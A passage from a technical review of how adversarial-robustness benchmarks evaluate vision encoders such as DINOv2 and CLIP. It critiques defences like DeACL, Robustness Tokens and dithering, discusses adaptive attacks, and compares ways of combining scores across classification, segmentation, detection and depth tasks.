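### DeACL on three tasks

The table below gives Kowalczuk and colleagues' scores for the DeACL copy of DINO Base. The last column compares the copy's clean score with the original encoder's.

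| Dataset and metric | Clean | Representation attack | Task attack | Change in clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, accuracy | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| CIFAR100, accuracy | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| STL10, accuracy | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| ADE20k, mIoU | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| CityScapes, mIoU | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| PASCAL VOC, mIoU | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
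| NYU-Depth, RMSE | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 | +0.07 |

Under task attacks, the defence made almost no difference outside STL10. The defended encoder had a depth error of 1.71, compared with 1.79 for the original. On CityScapes the defended encoder scored 0.03 and the original 0.06, but both scores are too close to zero to rank the encoders.

The defence also reduced clean performance more on dense tasks, lowering mIoU on CityScapes by a fifth but accuracy on CIFAR10 by only about 3%. Kowalczuk and colleagues don't state which tokens their version of the loss compares. If it covers only the class token, the patch tokens could drift during tuning, which would explain the difference.

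Longer tuning would probably not have helped. Resistance to the representation attack rose for about 10 epochs and then levelled off, while scores under the task attacks barely changed in 100 epochs. STL10 was again the exception, improving during the first 20 epochs.

### Training data or training budget

On CIFAR10, under 20 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255, DeACL kept an accuracy of 54% in Zhang and colleagues' study but 2% in Kowalczuk and colleagues' study. Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the difference to a mismatch between training and test data. Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR10 throughout, whereas the DINO encoder that Kowalczuk and colleagues tested was both trained and tuned on ImageNet. STL10 fits this explanation because its images come from ImageNet.

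The STL10 result is weak support, however, because STL10 may be easier to defend. Even without a defence, DINOv2 Base kept an accuracy of 0.20 on STL10 under the representation attack, compared with 0.04 on CIFAR10. The defended encoder's accuracy of 0.23 is also less than half of what Zhang and colleagues measured when all their data matched. PASCAL VOC's photographs of everyday objects resemble ImageNet far more than CIFAR's tiny images do, but the defence gave no useful protection on PASCAL VOC under the task attack.

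Experiments on CLIP give better evidence that tuning data matters. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang et al. (2026) argue that adversarial tuning on ImageNet's class labels limits how well robustness carries over to other datasets. They instead tuned CLIP on a million captioned web images, about as many images as ImageNet contains, and report better results than earlier methods across 14 classification datasets. But they also changed the training loss, so the gain can't be attributed to the data alone.

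The attack budget is another possible cause. Kowalczuk and colleagues give a training limit of ε = 4/255 in their appendix, but they tested at 8/255, so the encoder was never trained to resist the larger changes.

They also trained without weight decay. Zhang and colleagues found that reducing weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.000001 lowered accuracy under PGD from 54.0% to 40.5%. This loss is substantial, but much too small to explain a fall to 2%.

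Researchers could separate the effects of data and budget by tuning four copies of the same DINO encoder and running PGD on each with CIFAR10 images at 8/255. The table gives the accuracy each explanation predicts.

| Tuning data | Training ε | Data is the cause | Budget is the cause | Both must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Low | Low | Low |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | Low | High | Low |
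| CIFAR10 | 4/255 | High | Low | Low |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | High | High | High |

If all four did badly, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in the architecture or in the teacher's own training on ImageNet. Everything else, including weight decay and the method for making attacked images, has to stay the same.

Researchers could also run a check that needs no training, by attacking both the existing defended encoder and the original at 4/255. Any network does better at a smaller ε, so the useful measure is the gap between the two encoders. If the defended one still had no advantage at 4/255, the budget would not be the main cause.

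The result is useful even without these experiments, because a benchmark with only the representation attack would have listed this encoder as robust. But the result doesn't show that DeACL fails on several tasks when its training budget matches the test budget.

### Adversarially tuned CLIP encoders

CLIP is convenient for testing whether a defence carries over between tasks, because developers can tune its image encoder once and insert it into a larger system. Two common tuning methods are TeCoA and FARE. TeCoA trains CLIP to match attacked ImageNet images with the right class names. FARE uses no labels and trains the encoder to keep its representation of an attacked image close to the original CLIP's representation of the clean image.

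Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend FARE with captions in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. Their method, DAFT, also pulls an attacked image's representation towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption. They put encoders tuned with each method into LLaVA, without retraining the language model, and compared them on classification, captioning and question answering with ε = 2/255.

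They conclude that TeCoA's robustness is largely limited to classification. FARE's carries over to the other tasks but weakens under attacks designed for vision-language models, and DAFT does better than the earlier methods on all three tasks. In one of their examples, the TeCoA and FARE versions captioned an attacked photograph of a crane lifting concrete as a giraffe, while the DAFT version described it correctly.

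The caption to those examples suggests that Wang and colleagues generated the attacked images against the original LLaVA, then swapped in the tuned encoders. If so, the examples test whether attacks transfer to the tuned encoders, and an attack made through each tuned encoder would be harder to resist. The comparison also includes no dense task.

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, do include segmentation, along with classification and question answering, but they used a different kind of difficult image. None of their attacks is limited by ε. They tested 22 models, six of them CLIP encoders tuned with FARE or TeCoA, on images that include:

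- ImageNet-A, 7,500 unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong.
- RTA-100, 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading written label attached.
- Generated pictures of animals, from prompts that an automatic search had chosen because they cause errors.

The tuned CLIP encoders were 34.17% accurate on ImageNet-A and 31.6% accurate on RTA-100, lower than ordinary CLIP on both. SigLIP 2 did best overall. Segmentation quality generally fell substantially on the generated animals and on images with misleading text. Misleading text had comparatively little effect on BLIP2, another vision-language model family in the test, but BLIP2 segmented poorly overall. Across all three tasks, Jia and colleagues found that gains from adversarial tuning often came with worse clean performance and failed to carry over to other kinds of attack.

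These figures don't contradict the gains under PGD, because an encoder can resist tiny pixel changes and still fail when the image contains a misleading sticker. The model families also differ in size and architecture, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of adversarial tuning. But a developer learns very little from the label "robust", so a benchmark should state the norm and ε beside every defended entry.

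### Robustness Tokens

DeACL and the CLIP methods change the encoder's weights, whereas *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) keeps them fixed and adds ten learned vectors to the encoder's input, beside the class and patch tokens. It trains these vectors to leave the representation of a clean image unchanged and to move the representation of an attacked image back towards that of the clean one. Training took about 200 steps on 1,600 ImageNet images.

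They tested DINOv2 on ImageNet classification and ADE20k segmentation. The attack was 30 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255 and a PSNR of at least 40 dB. Each cell gives the percentage score without the extra tokens, then with them.

| Encoder | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | mIoU, clean | mIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small | 80.0 / 78.5 | 0.0 / 31.9 | 41.0 / 40.6 | 2.8 / 24.6 |
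| DINOv2 Base | 83.4 / 83.1 | 0.0 / 50.0 | 45.1 / 45.0 | 3.1 / 23.4 |
| DINOv2 Large | 85.5 / 84.2 | 0.3 / 62.9 | 45.1 / 45.5 | 4.5 / 21.2 |
| DINOv2 Giant | 85.2 / 85.6 | 0.3 / 63.1 | 46.6 / 47.2 | 4.7 / 23.3 |

The clean scores hardly change, and the attacked scores rise on both tasks. Attacked accuracy doubles from the smallest encoder to the largest, but attacked mIoU does not rise steadily with encoder size and is highest for the Small encoder. Anyone choosing an encoder by its classification score would therefore pick the wrong one for segmentation. The tokens were also trained on ImageNet, which may have given them an advantage on the ImageNet test.

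The larger problem is that the attacker didn't have the tokens. The developers assume that the defender keeps them secret, so they used the original encoder, without the tokens, to make every attacked image. They call this a white-box attack because the attacker has all the public weights, but it is in effect a transfer attack. AutoAttack is a strong attack and gave similar results, with an accuracy of 46.4% for DINOv2 Base, but it doesn't test the defence either because they ran it on the original encoder too.

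The published scores measure robustness only against an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train their own tokens, because training is so quick. An evaluator could test this by training several sets of tokens with different random seeds, crafting images that attack the encoder through all of those sets at once, and scoring the images on the encoder with the secret set. A second test should give the attacker the real tokens.

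### Adaptive attacks and the dithering defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. *Dithering Defense* includes one, which shows how much work such a test takes. The paper's defence processes the image before it reaches the encoder, so it suits encoders that nobody wants to retrain.

Floyd–Steinberg dithering is a technique for printing pictures with few colours. It goes through the image pixel by pixel, rounds each colour value to the nearest of K levels, and spreads the rounding error over neighbours it hasn't reached yet. With K = 3, the levels are 0, 127.5 and 255. A value of 100 becomes 127.5, which is 27.5 too high, so the algorithm subtracts 7/16 of the error (about 12) from the next pixel and the rest from three pixels in the row below. This keeps the area's brightness roughly the same.

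If an attacker raises the 100 to 103, it still becomes 127.5. The error is now 24.5 instead of 27.5, so the attacker's change still reaches the encoder, but in a scrambled form. A Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, then smooths out the dots.

The table gives the results for K = 3 with blur, which the paper treats as its best setting. MI-FGSM is a version of PGD that keeps some of its previous direction at each step. SPICE measures whether a caption mentions the right objects and relations. Scores are percentages, except for depth, and all attacks use ε = 3/255.

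| Task | Undefended, clean | Undefended, worst attack | Defended, clean | Defended, PGD | Defended, MI-FGSM | Defended, SIA | Defended, adaptive SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 94.9 | 0.0 | 90.8 | 89.0 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| Segmentation, mIoU | 79.3 | 10.5 | 72.1 | 71.4 | 70.3 | 64.6 | 63.2 |
| Depth, RMSE | 0.55 | 6.41 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Retrieval | 84.5 | 0.5 | 77.1 | 75.7 | 75.1 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
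| Captioning, SPICE | 24.9 | 5.8 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 16.6 | Not tested |
| Yes/no questions | 95.9 | 71.0 | 90.9 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 88.0 | Not tested |
| Counting questions | 72.7 | 32.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.0 | 52.1 | Not tested |

SIA did the most damage to the defended DINOv2 encoder, although PGD was stronger when there was no defence. An evaluator who chose the attack using the undefended encoder would have reported the defended encoder's accuracy as 89.0% instead of 79.6%. The defence also lowers performance on clean inputs, by about 4 points for classification and 16 points for counting questions.

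Much of the protection comes from the blur. Blur alone kept 69.7% accuracy under SIA, so dithering added about 10 points.

An ordinary attack can't get a useful gradient through dithering because of the rounding step. Raising a value from 100 to 100.1 leaves the output at 127.5, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. The adaptive attack uses a straight-through estimator, which rounds normally in the forward pass but computes gradients as if the rounding step's output rose by exactly as much as its input. The resulting gradient is inexact but may still point in a harmful direction.

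*Dithering Defense* tests three adaptive attacks on DINOv2's four tasks. The attacker rounds the image to 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 levels, either at every step or at each step with a probability of one half, which makes ten versions of each attack. The paper reports the worst result of the ten. Adaptive SIA lowered classification by a further 2.2 points, segmentation by 1.4 and retrieval by 0.8. The paper has no adaptive test for captioning or question answering.

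The most serious omission is probably that the paper doesn't describe the blur as part of the attacker's calculation. Blur is a weighted average, so an attacker can compute its exact gradient without an estimator. An encoder protected only by blur kept 67.4% accuracy under the adaptive attack. This figure probably overstates how well blur works as a defence, because a smooth pattern with a strength of 3/255 passes through it almost unchanged. The attack probably never searched for such a pattern.

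Other results in the paper also suggest a weak search:

- When the attacker always rounded the image, accuracy on the undefended encoder rose from 0.39% to 91.61%. An attack that can't defeat an encoder with no defence can't test one that has a defence.
- An attacker who used the defender's own three levels half the time left accuracy at 81.0%, compared with 79.6% for one who ignored the defence. Knowing more should not make an attacker weaker.
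- The worst adaptive depth error was 0.79, below the 0.80 of ordinary SIA. An informed attacker could have submitted the ordinary SIA images, so the true worst case is at least 0.80.

According to the paper, the first of these occurs because constant rounding constrains the gradients too much. That is plausible, but it also means half of the ten versions contributed little. The adaptive accuracy of 77.3% is therefore an upper bound, and possibly a loose one.

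A more convincing test would follow these steps.

1. Run the complete defence at every attack step, with the same K and the same blur.
2. Compute the exact gradient through the blur and use the estimator only for the rounding.
3. Run the same attack on an encoder with blur alone. Accuracy should fall close to zero, and if it doesn't, repair the attack before going further.
4. Add an attack that needs no gradients, such as Square Attack.
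5. Keep the worst result for each image over all the adaptive and ordinary attacks, and repeat the procedure for every task.

Zhang and colleagues note that most early defences based on image processing gave a false sense of robustness. Dithering may be an exception, but the published test can't establish that.

### Entry rules for defended encoders

RobustBench avoids many of these problems by restricting which models it accepts. Croce and colleagues require a classifier to have generally nonzero gradients, to always give the same output for the same image, and to run no optimisation during prediction. AutoAttack is much less reliable when a model breaks one of these rules.

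DeACL and the tuned CLIP encoders meet all three requirements. Robustness Tokens also meet them if the evaluator receives the tokens. Dithering fails the first requirement because of its rounding. *Dithering Defense* compares dithering with defences that add random noise and then remove it with a diffusion model. Those defences fail the second requirement.

A benchmark for shared encoders could apply the same restrictions to its main ranking and list other defences separately, requiring an adaptive attack for each. Excluding these defences would remove most of those that a developer can add to a frozen encoder. If a defence uses random noise, the attacker should average gradients over many draws of the noise.

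The benchmark must also define what belongs to the encoder. A simple definition is everything between the 8-bit image a user submits and the representation the adaptor receives. Dithering, blur and extra tokens then count as part of the encoder, and the attacker may compute gradients through them. ε applies to the image before any processing. If a defence depends on a secret, the main score should be measured against an attacker who knows it. A second score can show how much the secrecy helps.

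Every defended encoder needs an undefended counterpart with the same starting weights, adaptor architecture and adaptor training. For a defence with several parts, the benchmark should also test the simplest part alone, as the results for blur show. Pulfer and colleagues trained new adaptors for the encoders with extra tokens, while some of the adaptors in *Dithering Defense* are Meta's own, trained on ordinary images. A new adaptor might recover some of the clean performance lost to dithering, so the evaluator should retrain it for both encoders or for neither.

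The encoder should stay frozen while the adaptor trains, because adversarially training the whole network can hide nearly all the differences between encoders. RobustSSL, a leaderboard of robust self-supervised encoders, offers several fine-tuning modes, and the choice of mode greatly affects the results. Zhang and colleagues compared five defended encoders on CIFAR10. With the encoders frozen, accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 16.1% to 45.3%. After adversarial training of the whole network, it ranged only from 47.9% to 50.4%, and a network trained that way without any self-supervised stage reached 46.2%.

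Their results also support using a full ensemble of attacks on defended encoders. An encoder trained with the RoCL method was 3 points behind one trained with the ACL method under PGD (39.5% versus 42.9%), but 16 points behind under AutoAttack (23.4% versus 39.1%).

Developers should submit one setting of the defence for all tasks and choose it on validation images. In *Dithering Defense*, a blur tuned for retrieval alone raised the score under SIA from 71.7% to 77.3%. The best setting can also depend on the encoder. With DINOv2 Large and K = 3, retrieval under SIA was 88.9% without blur and 83.2% with it. The paper uses one setting for all tasks in its main comparison, which is the right choice, but a benchmark can't count on every developer to do the same.

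Each entry should state:

- The norm, ε, step size and number of steps used in training.
- The datasets used for pretraining and for the defence, with a mark beside any test dataset that shares images with them.
- The network on which the developers made their training attacks.
- The tokens that the training loss compared.
- The weight decay and the augmentation, meaning the random alterations to training images. With heavy augmentation on the attacked images, DeACL's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.3% to less than 8%.

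The sweep over ε should include the training ε and at least one larger value for both the defended encoder and its twin. For Kowalczuk and colleagues' DeACL copy, that means 4/255 and 8/255. If the defended encoder beats its twin at 4/255 but not at 8/255, the defence works only within its training budget. If it does no better at either value, testing beyond the training budget doesn't explain the failure. Defences trained at different values of ε should be compared across their full curves, because a test at 4/255 alone would favour an encoder trained at 4/255 over one trained at 2/255, regardless of which method is better.

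## Comparing and combining scores across tasks

Suppose an encoder loses half of its classification accuracy under attack and three quarters of its segmentation score. The gap could arise because its patch tokens are easier to attack than its class token, or because the two tests used different attacks, metrics or datasets, as they usually do.

The study by Çağatan and colleagues is the best one for examining this risk. It tests the same eight frozen ResNet-50s on three tasks and publishes a separate score for every attack, so readers can recalculate its averages. Classification looks by far the most robust task when the scores are averaged, but the scores for individual attacks don't support that conclusion.

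### One study with three sets of attacks

Each cell below gives an encoder's score under attack in per cent, averaged over all attacks, with the percentage drop from its clean score in brackets. The metric is accuracy for ImageNet, mIoU for PASCAL VOC and CityScapes, and mean average precision for the two detection datasets, INRIA Person and COCO.

| Encoder | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC | CityScapes | INRIA Person | COCO |
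|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 36.5 (49) | 20.5 (73) | 15.0 (77) | 21.9 (75) | 18.8 (50) |
| BYOL | 38.9 (48) | 19.0 (75) | 10.1 (84) | 17.1 (80) | 17.9 (55) |
| DINO | 34.2 (55) | 18.8 (76) | 16.1 (75) | 22.0 (75) | 16.3 (58) |
| MoCoV3 | 40.5 (46) | 19.8 (74) | 15.4 (76) | 18.4 (79) | 17.9 (56) |
| SimCLR | 32.1 (53) | 19.3 (74) | 14.4 (76) | 13.1 (85) | 12.8 (60) |
| Supervised | 34.5 (55) | 16.5 (78) | 16.1 (74) | 18.0 (79) | 12.3 (67) |
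| SwAV | 32.6 (57) | 19.2 (75) | 16.8 (75) | 20.5 (76) | 16.9 (56) |
| VICReg | 37.0 (48) | 20.5 (74) | 15.6 (76) | 14.0 (84) | 16.5 (57) |

The drops are 46% to 57% on ImageNet, 73% to 78% on PASCAL VOC and 75% to 85% on INRIA Person, and the attacks that caused them have little in common.

| | Classification | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptor | Linear layer | DeepLabV3+ | Faster R-CNN |
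| Attacks | 18 that make a new change for each image, 16 universal | Alma, Asma, DAG, DDN, FGSM, FMN, PGD | A patch optimised in seven ways: Optim, BIM, MIM, SGD, PGD, Adam, Nesterov |
| What the attacker changes | Usually the whole image, slightly | The whole image, slightly | A small area on each person, freely |
| Published limits | For 7 of the 34 attacks | None | None |
| Reported score | Mean over attacks | Mean over attacks | Mean over attacks |

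A universal attack adds one fixed pattern to every image, so it is normally weaker than an attack computed separately for each image. Almost half of the ImageNet attacks are universal, but none of the segmentation attacks are. The seven ImageNet attacks with published limits are versions of FGSM and PGD. Six of them use an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25 or 1. These limits are presumably in 255ths, because a limit of 1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 would let the attacker replace the whole image. The seventh uses an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The PGD versions run for 20 or 40 steps.

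The detection attacks follow *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which optimised one square patch and pasted it onto the centre of every person in every image. The patch is plainly visible, and no ε limits its colours. A larger drop in detection therefore can't show that detection is more fragile than classification, because the attacks had different constraints.

The dataset also matters. On COCO, the same kind of detector lost only 50% to 67%, a range that overlaps with ImageNet's. Huang and colleagues' patch targets people, but COCO has 80 object classes. Çağatan and colleagues don't specify whether they kept that target. If they did, the patch would have left many objects in COCO unaffected.

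### Averages, single attacks and worst cases

There are three ways to calculate the drop for each task from the published scores. The ranges below are percentages and cover all eight encoders. For ImageNet, the PGD row uses the version with ε = 1/255 and 40 steps.

| Attacks counted | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC | INRIA Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all attacks | 46–57 | 73–78 | 75–85 |
| PGD only | 98–100 | 82–86 | 6–15 |
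| Most damaging attack | 100 | 100 | 98–100 |

Detection performance drops most when all attacks count equally. When only PGD counts, the order reverses and detection performance hardly drops. Under the most damaging attack, every encoder fails almost completely on all three datasets, and the apparent advantage of classification disappears.

ImageNet scores well on average because its set includes many weak attacks. For Barlow Twins, eight of the 34 attacks left at least 80% of the clean accuracy intact, including one that changes a single pixel. Adding ten more attacks like that one would raise the average without changing the encoder, the adaptor or the danger from a competent attacker.

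The PGD result on detection looks like a failed search for an effective patch. As usually defined, PGD and BIM differ only in PGD's random start. Yet with the VICReg encoder, the BIM patch cut mean average precision from 88.4 to 10.3, while the PGD patch cut it only to 81.3. Huang and colleagues' PGD patch, by contrast, reduced the YOLO v5 detector's score to 1.6.

They also tried a plain grey patch, which lowered the scores of eight detectors by 18% to 38%. The PGD patches in the later study lowered them by only 6% to 15%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Huang and colleagues counted each detector's own predictions on clean images as the correct answers. Still, an optimised patch should do more damage than a grey one, so a detection benchmark should include the grey patch as a control.

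Failed attacks also distort comparisons between encoders. Barlow Twins beat VICReg by 7.9 points on INRIA Person, but about 4.9 of those points come from BIM alone, which left Barlow Twins at 44.9 and VICReg at 10.3. Four other optimisation methods pushed both encoders below 5.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* avoids the problem by reporting the worst score over its attacks, three for segmentation and two for detection. It also includes the attack budget in the name of its measure, ReM (reliability measure), with the norm in front, the number of steps below and ε above, so readers can't mistake a score at 8/255 for one at 4/255. The paper reports that averages led to the same findings, but its attacks are all iterative and share a budget, and an average misleads most when attacks vary widely in strength.

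### Did the attacks hit the segmentation network?

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* gives two reasons to suspect that the attacks mainly hit the segmentation network and not the encoder. All eight encoders lost about the same share of their mIoU, and robustness on ImageNet did not correlate strongly with segmentation performance. If the encoder's robustness made a difference, we would expect the encoders that were more robust on ImageNet to keep more of their mIoU.

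The similar losses may also be due to the design of the attacks. The set-up comes from *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022), which rated attacks by how little they had to change an image for a network to misclassify 99% of its pixels. Such an attack leaves the mIoU near zero for any network, however much the image had to change.

For example, their attack, ALMA prox, needed an average change of 0.26/255 to make an ordinary DeepLabV3+ network misclassify 99% of pixels on CityScapes. It needed 1.01/255, almost four times as much, for a network defended with DDC-AT. A table of mIoU would hide this difference, because both networks would score close to zero.

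The same thing appears to have happened to the eight encoders. Under Alma, six of them have exactly 99.02% of pixels wrong on PASCAL VOC, which is what an attack that stops at 99% would produce. Under DAG, all eight have more than 99.8% wrong, but under Asma, every encoder keeps at least 93% of its clean mIoU. Three of the seven attacks therefore make the encoders look alike whatever their robustness. Çağatan and colleagues don't publish the sizes of the changes, which could have separated the encoders.

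The weak correlation with ImageNet also has a problem. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings and ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The table shows this correlation for the encoders' percentage drops, first with all seven segmentation attacks and then without Asma.

| Datasets compared | All seven attacks | Without Asma |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and PASCAL VOC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
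| ImageNet and CityScapes | −0.81 | 0.10 |
| PASCAL VOC and CityScapes | −0.60 | −0.02 |

With only eight encoders, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The −0.81 correlation exceeds that threshold, and would mean that encoders which resist attacks on ImageNet are the most fragile on CityScapes. But the correlation disappears when one ineffective attack, Asma, is left out. Asma reduced BYOL's mIoU on CityScapes to 18.6 but left DINO's almost unchanged at 64.9, and differences like these determined much of the ranking.

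The encoder rankings also differ between the two segmentation datasets. The supervised encoder ranks last on PASCAL VOC and first on CityScapes, although both evaluations use the same kind of decoder and attacks. A ranking this unstable is unlikely to correlate with any other, so its mismatch with the ImageNet ranking is weak evidence about which part of the network the attacks exploited.

The paper's explanation may still be right, but its data can't distinguish it from the effect of the attacks. An evaluator who attacks the encoders with both DeepLabV3+ and a linear adaptor should therefore record the smallest change that causes a fixed amount of damage. If the size of that change varied widely between encoders with the linear adaptor but only slightly with DeepLabV3+, the decoder would probably be the weak point.

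### Metrics that don't line up

A 50% fall in accuracy and a 50% fall in mIoU don't mean the same amount of damage, even with a perfect attack on every task. Rony and colleagues criticise mIoU as a measure of attacks because it is biased towards small regions, and instead report the share of pixels the network gets wrong.

The choice of metric changes the results for the eight encoders on PASCAL VOC. On the same attacked images, they lose 73% to 78% of their clean mIoU but 64% to 70% of their clean pixel accuracy, and SimCLR ranks fourth by mIoU and first by pixel accuracy. Readers also need to check whether a reported change is relative or in percentage points. Çağatan and colleagues report a 73% fall in Barlow Twins' mIoU, which is relative to the clean score, beside a 63% rise in its wrong pixels, which is a difference in percentage points.

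Depth error is harder to combine with the other metrics because it has no upper limit. The task attack on DINOv2 Base raised depth RMSE by 496%, while accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%. A simple average of percentage changes would therefore depend almost entirely on depth estimation.

A better scale measures how much of the useful performance survives. Let c be the clean score, a the attacked score and b the score of an adaptor that ignores the image. The share that survives is

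R = (a − b) / (c − b).

R is 1 if the attack does nothing, 0 if the attacked output is only as good as a blind guess, and negative if it is worse. R also works for RMSE, where lower is better, because both differences change sign.

The baseline b matters most where guessing scores well. *Dithering Defense* reports that an attack reduced PaliGemma's accuracy on yes/no questions from 95.9% to 82.4%, a loss of 14% of its original accuracy. With b at 50%, R is 32.4/45.9 = 0.71, so the model lost 29% of its advantage over guessing. On CIFAR100, where guessing gives 1%, subtracting b makes almost no difference.

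For depth, b could be the RMSE of predicting the average depth everywhere. Kowalczuk and colleagues don't publish this figure, and R depends heavily on it. Under the representation attack, the RMSE of their defended DINO encoder rose from 0.68 to 0.92. R would be 0.54 if b were 1.2, but only 0.25 if b were 1.0. A benchmark therefore has to publish b for every dataset, and the unadjusted scores beside R.

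Another option is to compare the size of change that the attacker needs on each task, for example the ε at which R falls to one half. This puts every task on the same scale of pixel values, but the result still depends on the attack. On an ordinary DeepLabV3+ network, Rony and colleagues needed an average change of 0.26/255 with ALMA prox and 7.51/255 with DAG, about 29 times as much. A designer who used DAG for segmentation and a better attack for classification would conclude that segmentation was far more robust.

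### Differences between datasets for one task

The DeACL copy of DINO is useful for studying datasets because its scores stayed well above zero under the representation attack. The table gives its percentage loss on each dataset, calculated from the scores published by Kowalczuk and colleagues. The middle column measures the loss relative to the DeACL copy's own clean score, and the last column measures it relative to the clean score of the original, undefended DINO.

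| Dataset | Loss from own clean score | Loss from the original's clean score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 20 | 22 |
| CIFAR100 | 24 | 28 |
| STL10 | 14 | 15 |
| CityScapes | 14 | 31 |
| PASCAL VOC | 41 | 46 |
| ADE20k | 42 | 48 |
| NYU-Depth (rise in RMSE) | 35 | 51 |

The encoder's scores fell from their clean values by an average of 19% on classification and 32% on segmentation. The gap between the tasks is 13 points, but the drops on the three segmentation datasets differ by up to 28 points. Segmentation would appear more robust than classification in a benchmark with only CIFAR10 and CityScapes, but much less robust in one with only CIFAR10 and ADE20k.

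As the last column shows, CityScapes stands out partly because DeACL had already lowered its clean mIoU by a fifth, so the attack had less left to remove. Measured from the original's clean scores, the average loss is 22% for classification and 42% for segmentation. This 20-point gap is now slightly larger than the 17-point range within segmentation, and every segmentation dataset loses more than any classification dataset.

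A benchmark can validly divide a defended encoder's score under attack by either its own clean score or the original encoder's. The first ratio isolates the effect of the attack, and the second also counts the clean performance lost to the defence. A defence can improve the first ratio by damaging clean performance, so a benchmark should rank defended encoders by the second and report both.

Three datasets for each task are still very few. A designer who wants to draw conclusions about segmentation in general should treat the datasets as a sample and report the range of results across them, since adding images to one dataset does not reduce the differences between datasets.

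### Combining tasks into one number

Leaderboards usually sort encoders by a single score. The table shows three ways to calculate one, using the percentage drops that Çağatan and colleagues measured for three encoders on ImageNet, CityScapes and INRIA Person. Lower is better in every column. The drops are averages over attacks that vary widely in strength, so the table is only an illustration of the three methods and can't be used to pick the best encoder.

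| Encoder | ImageNet | CityScapes | INRIA Person | Mean drop | Mean rank | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 48.8 | 77.2 | 75.3 | 67.1 | 2.33 | 77.2 |
| DINO | 54.6 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 68.3 | **1.67** | **75.5** |
| MoCoV3 | 45.6 | 75.9 | 78.9 | **66.8** | 2.00 | 78.9 |

MoCoV3 has the lowest mean drop, while DINO has the best mean rank and the best result on its worst task. If PASCAL VOC replaces CityScapes as the segmentation dataset, Barlow Twins is best on all three measures.

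**Mean drop** uses the size of every difference, but tasks with a wide range of drops affect it more. Here MoCoV3 wins because it leads DINO by nine points on ImageNet. Mean drop also requires all tasks to use comparable scales, so a benchmark that includes depth estimation would have to average R instead.

**Mean rank** needs no common scale, so it can include RMSE without adjustment, but it doesn't reflect the size of the differences. DINO's lead of 0.4 points on CityScapes counts as much as Barlow Twins' lead of 5.8 points over DINO on ImageNet. An encoder's rank also depends on which others are in the table. DINO ranks above MoCoV3 in this group of three, but the two tie at 3.33 when all eight encoders are included.

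**Worst task** suits a developer who needs every task to work, because a good score on one task can't make up for a failure on another. It only makes sense if the attacks are equally thorough on every task, since otherwise it selects the task with the harshest attacks. For all eight encoders in this study, the worst task is segmentation or detection, so ImageNet scores would not affect the ranking.

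The safest choice is to publish no combined number. A benchmark can instead report when one encoder does at least as well as another on every task and better on at least one, because that ranking holds for any positive weights a user gives the tasks. None of the three encoders in the table beats another in this way. A developer who needs one number can choose weights that match the application, since a company that only segments street scenes, for example, has no reason to count ImageNet.

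If a leaderboard has to rank its entries, mean R over tasks is a reasonable default, with the datasets for each task averaged first so that a task with three datasets doesn't count three times. The designer should choose the ranking rule before running any attack and check whether the winner changes under the other rules. If it does, the leaderboard should show a tie.

### What a benchmark can claim

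The claims below run from the best supported to the least.

1. **One encoder is more robust than another on a given task.** The dataset, metric, adaptor design and attack budget are the same for both encoders, so most of the problems above cancel out. The attacks still have to be strong enough for both, and the scores have to be clear of zero. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found that ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 made almost every segmentation network fail completely, which left nothing to compare, while ℓ2 attacks preserved some differences. A comparison between a defended encoder and its undefended twin belongs here too.

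2. **The ranking of encoders is consistent across datasets or tasks.** Ranks come from within each task, so the metrics don't need to match. With linear adaptors and the same attacks throughout, Çağatan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between drops on ImageNet and drops on other classification datasets. That is good evidence of consistency within classification. The correlations with segmentation aren't good evidence either way, since one attack could change −0.81 to 0.10. A benchmark should recalculate each correlation with one attack left out at a time, and use many more than eight encoders.

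3. **One task is more vulnerable than another.** This claim compares different metrics, and usually different images, adaptors and attacks. None of the studies examined here controls all of these. Kowalczuk and colleagues came fairly close by using linear adaptors and one kind of representation attack, but the choice of dataset and denominator still decided how large the gap between classification and segmentation was.

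An evaluator who wants to make the third claim should attack the images using only the encoder and score the same attacked images on both tasks, as Pulfer and colleagues did for classification and segmentation on PASCAL VOC. NYU-Depth allows a similar test because it has labels for segmentation and depth. The evaluator could then say that this attack destroys more of the useful performance on one task than on the other, as measured by R. The result would not show that the task itself is more vulnerable, because another attack could reverse the order.

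### A model results sheet

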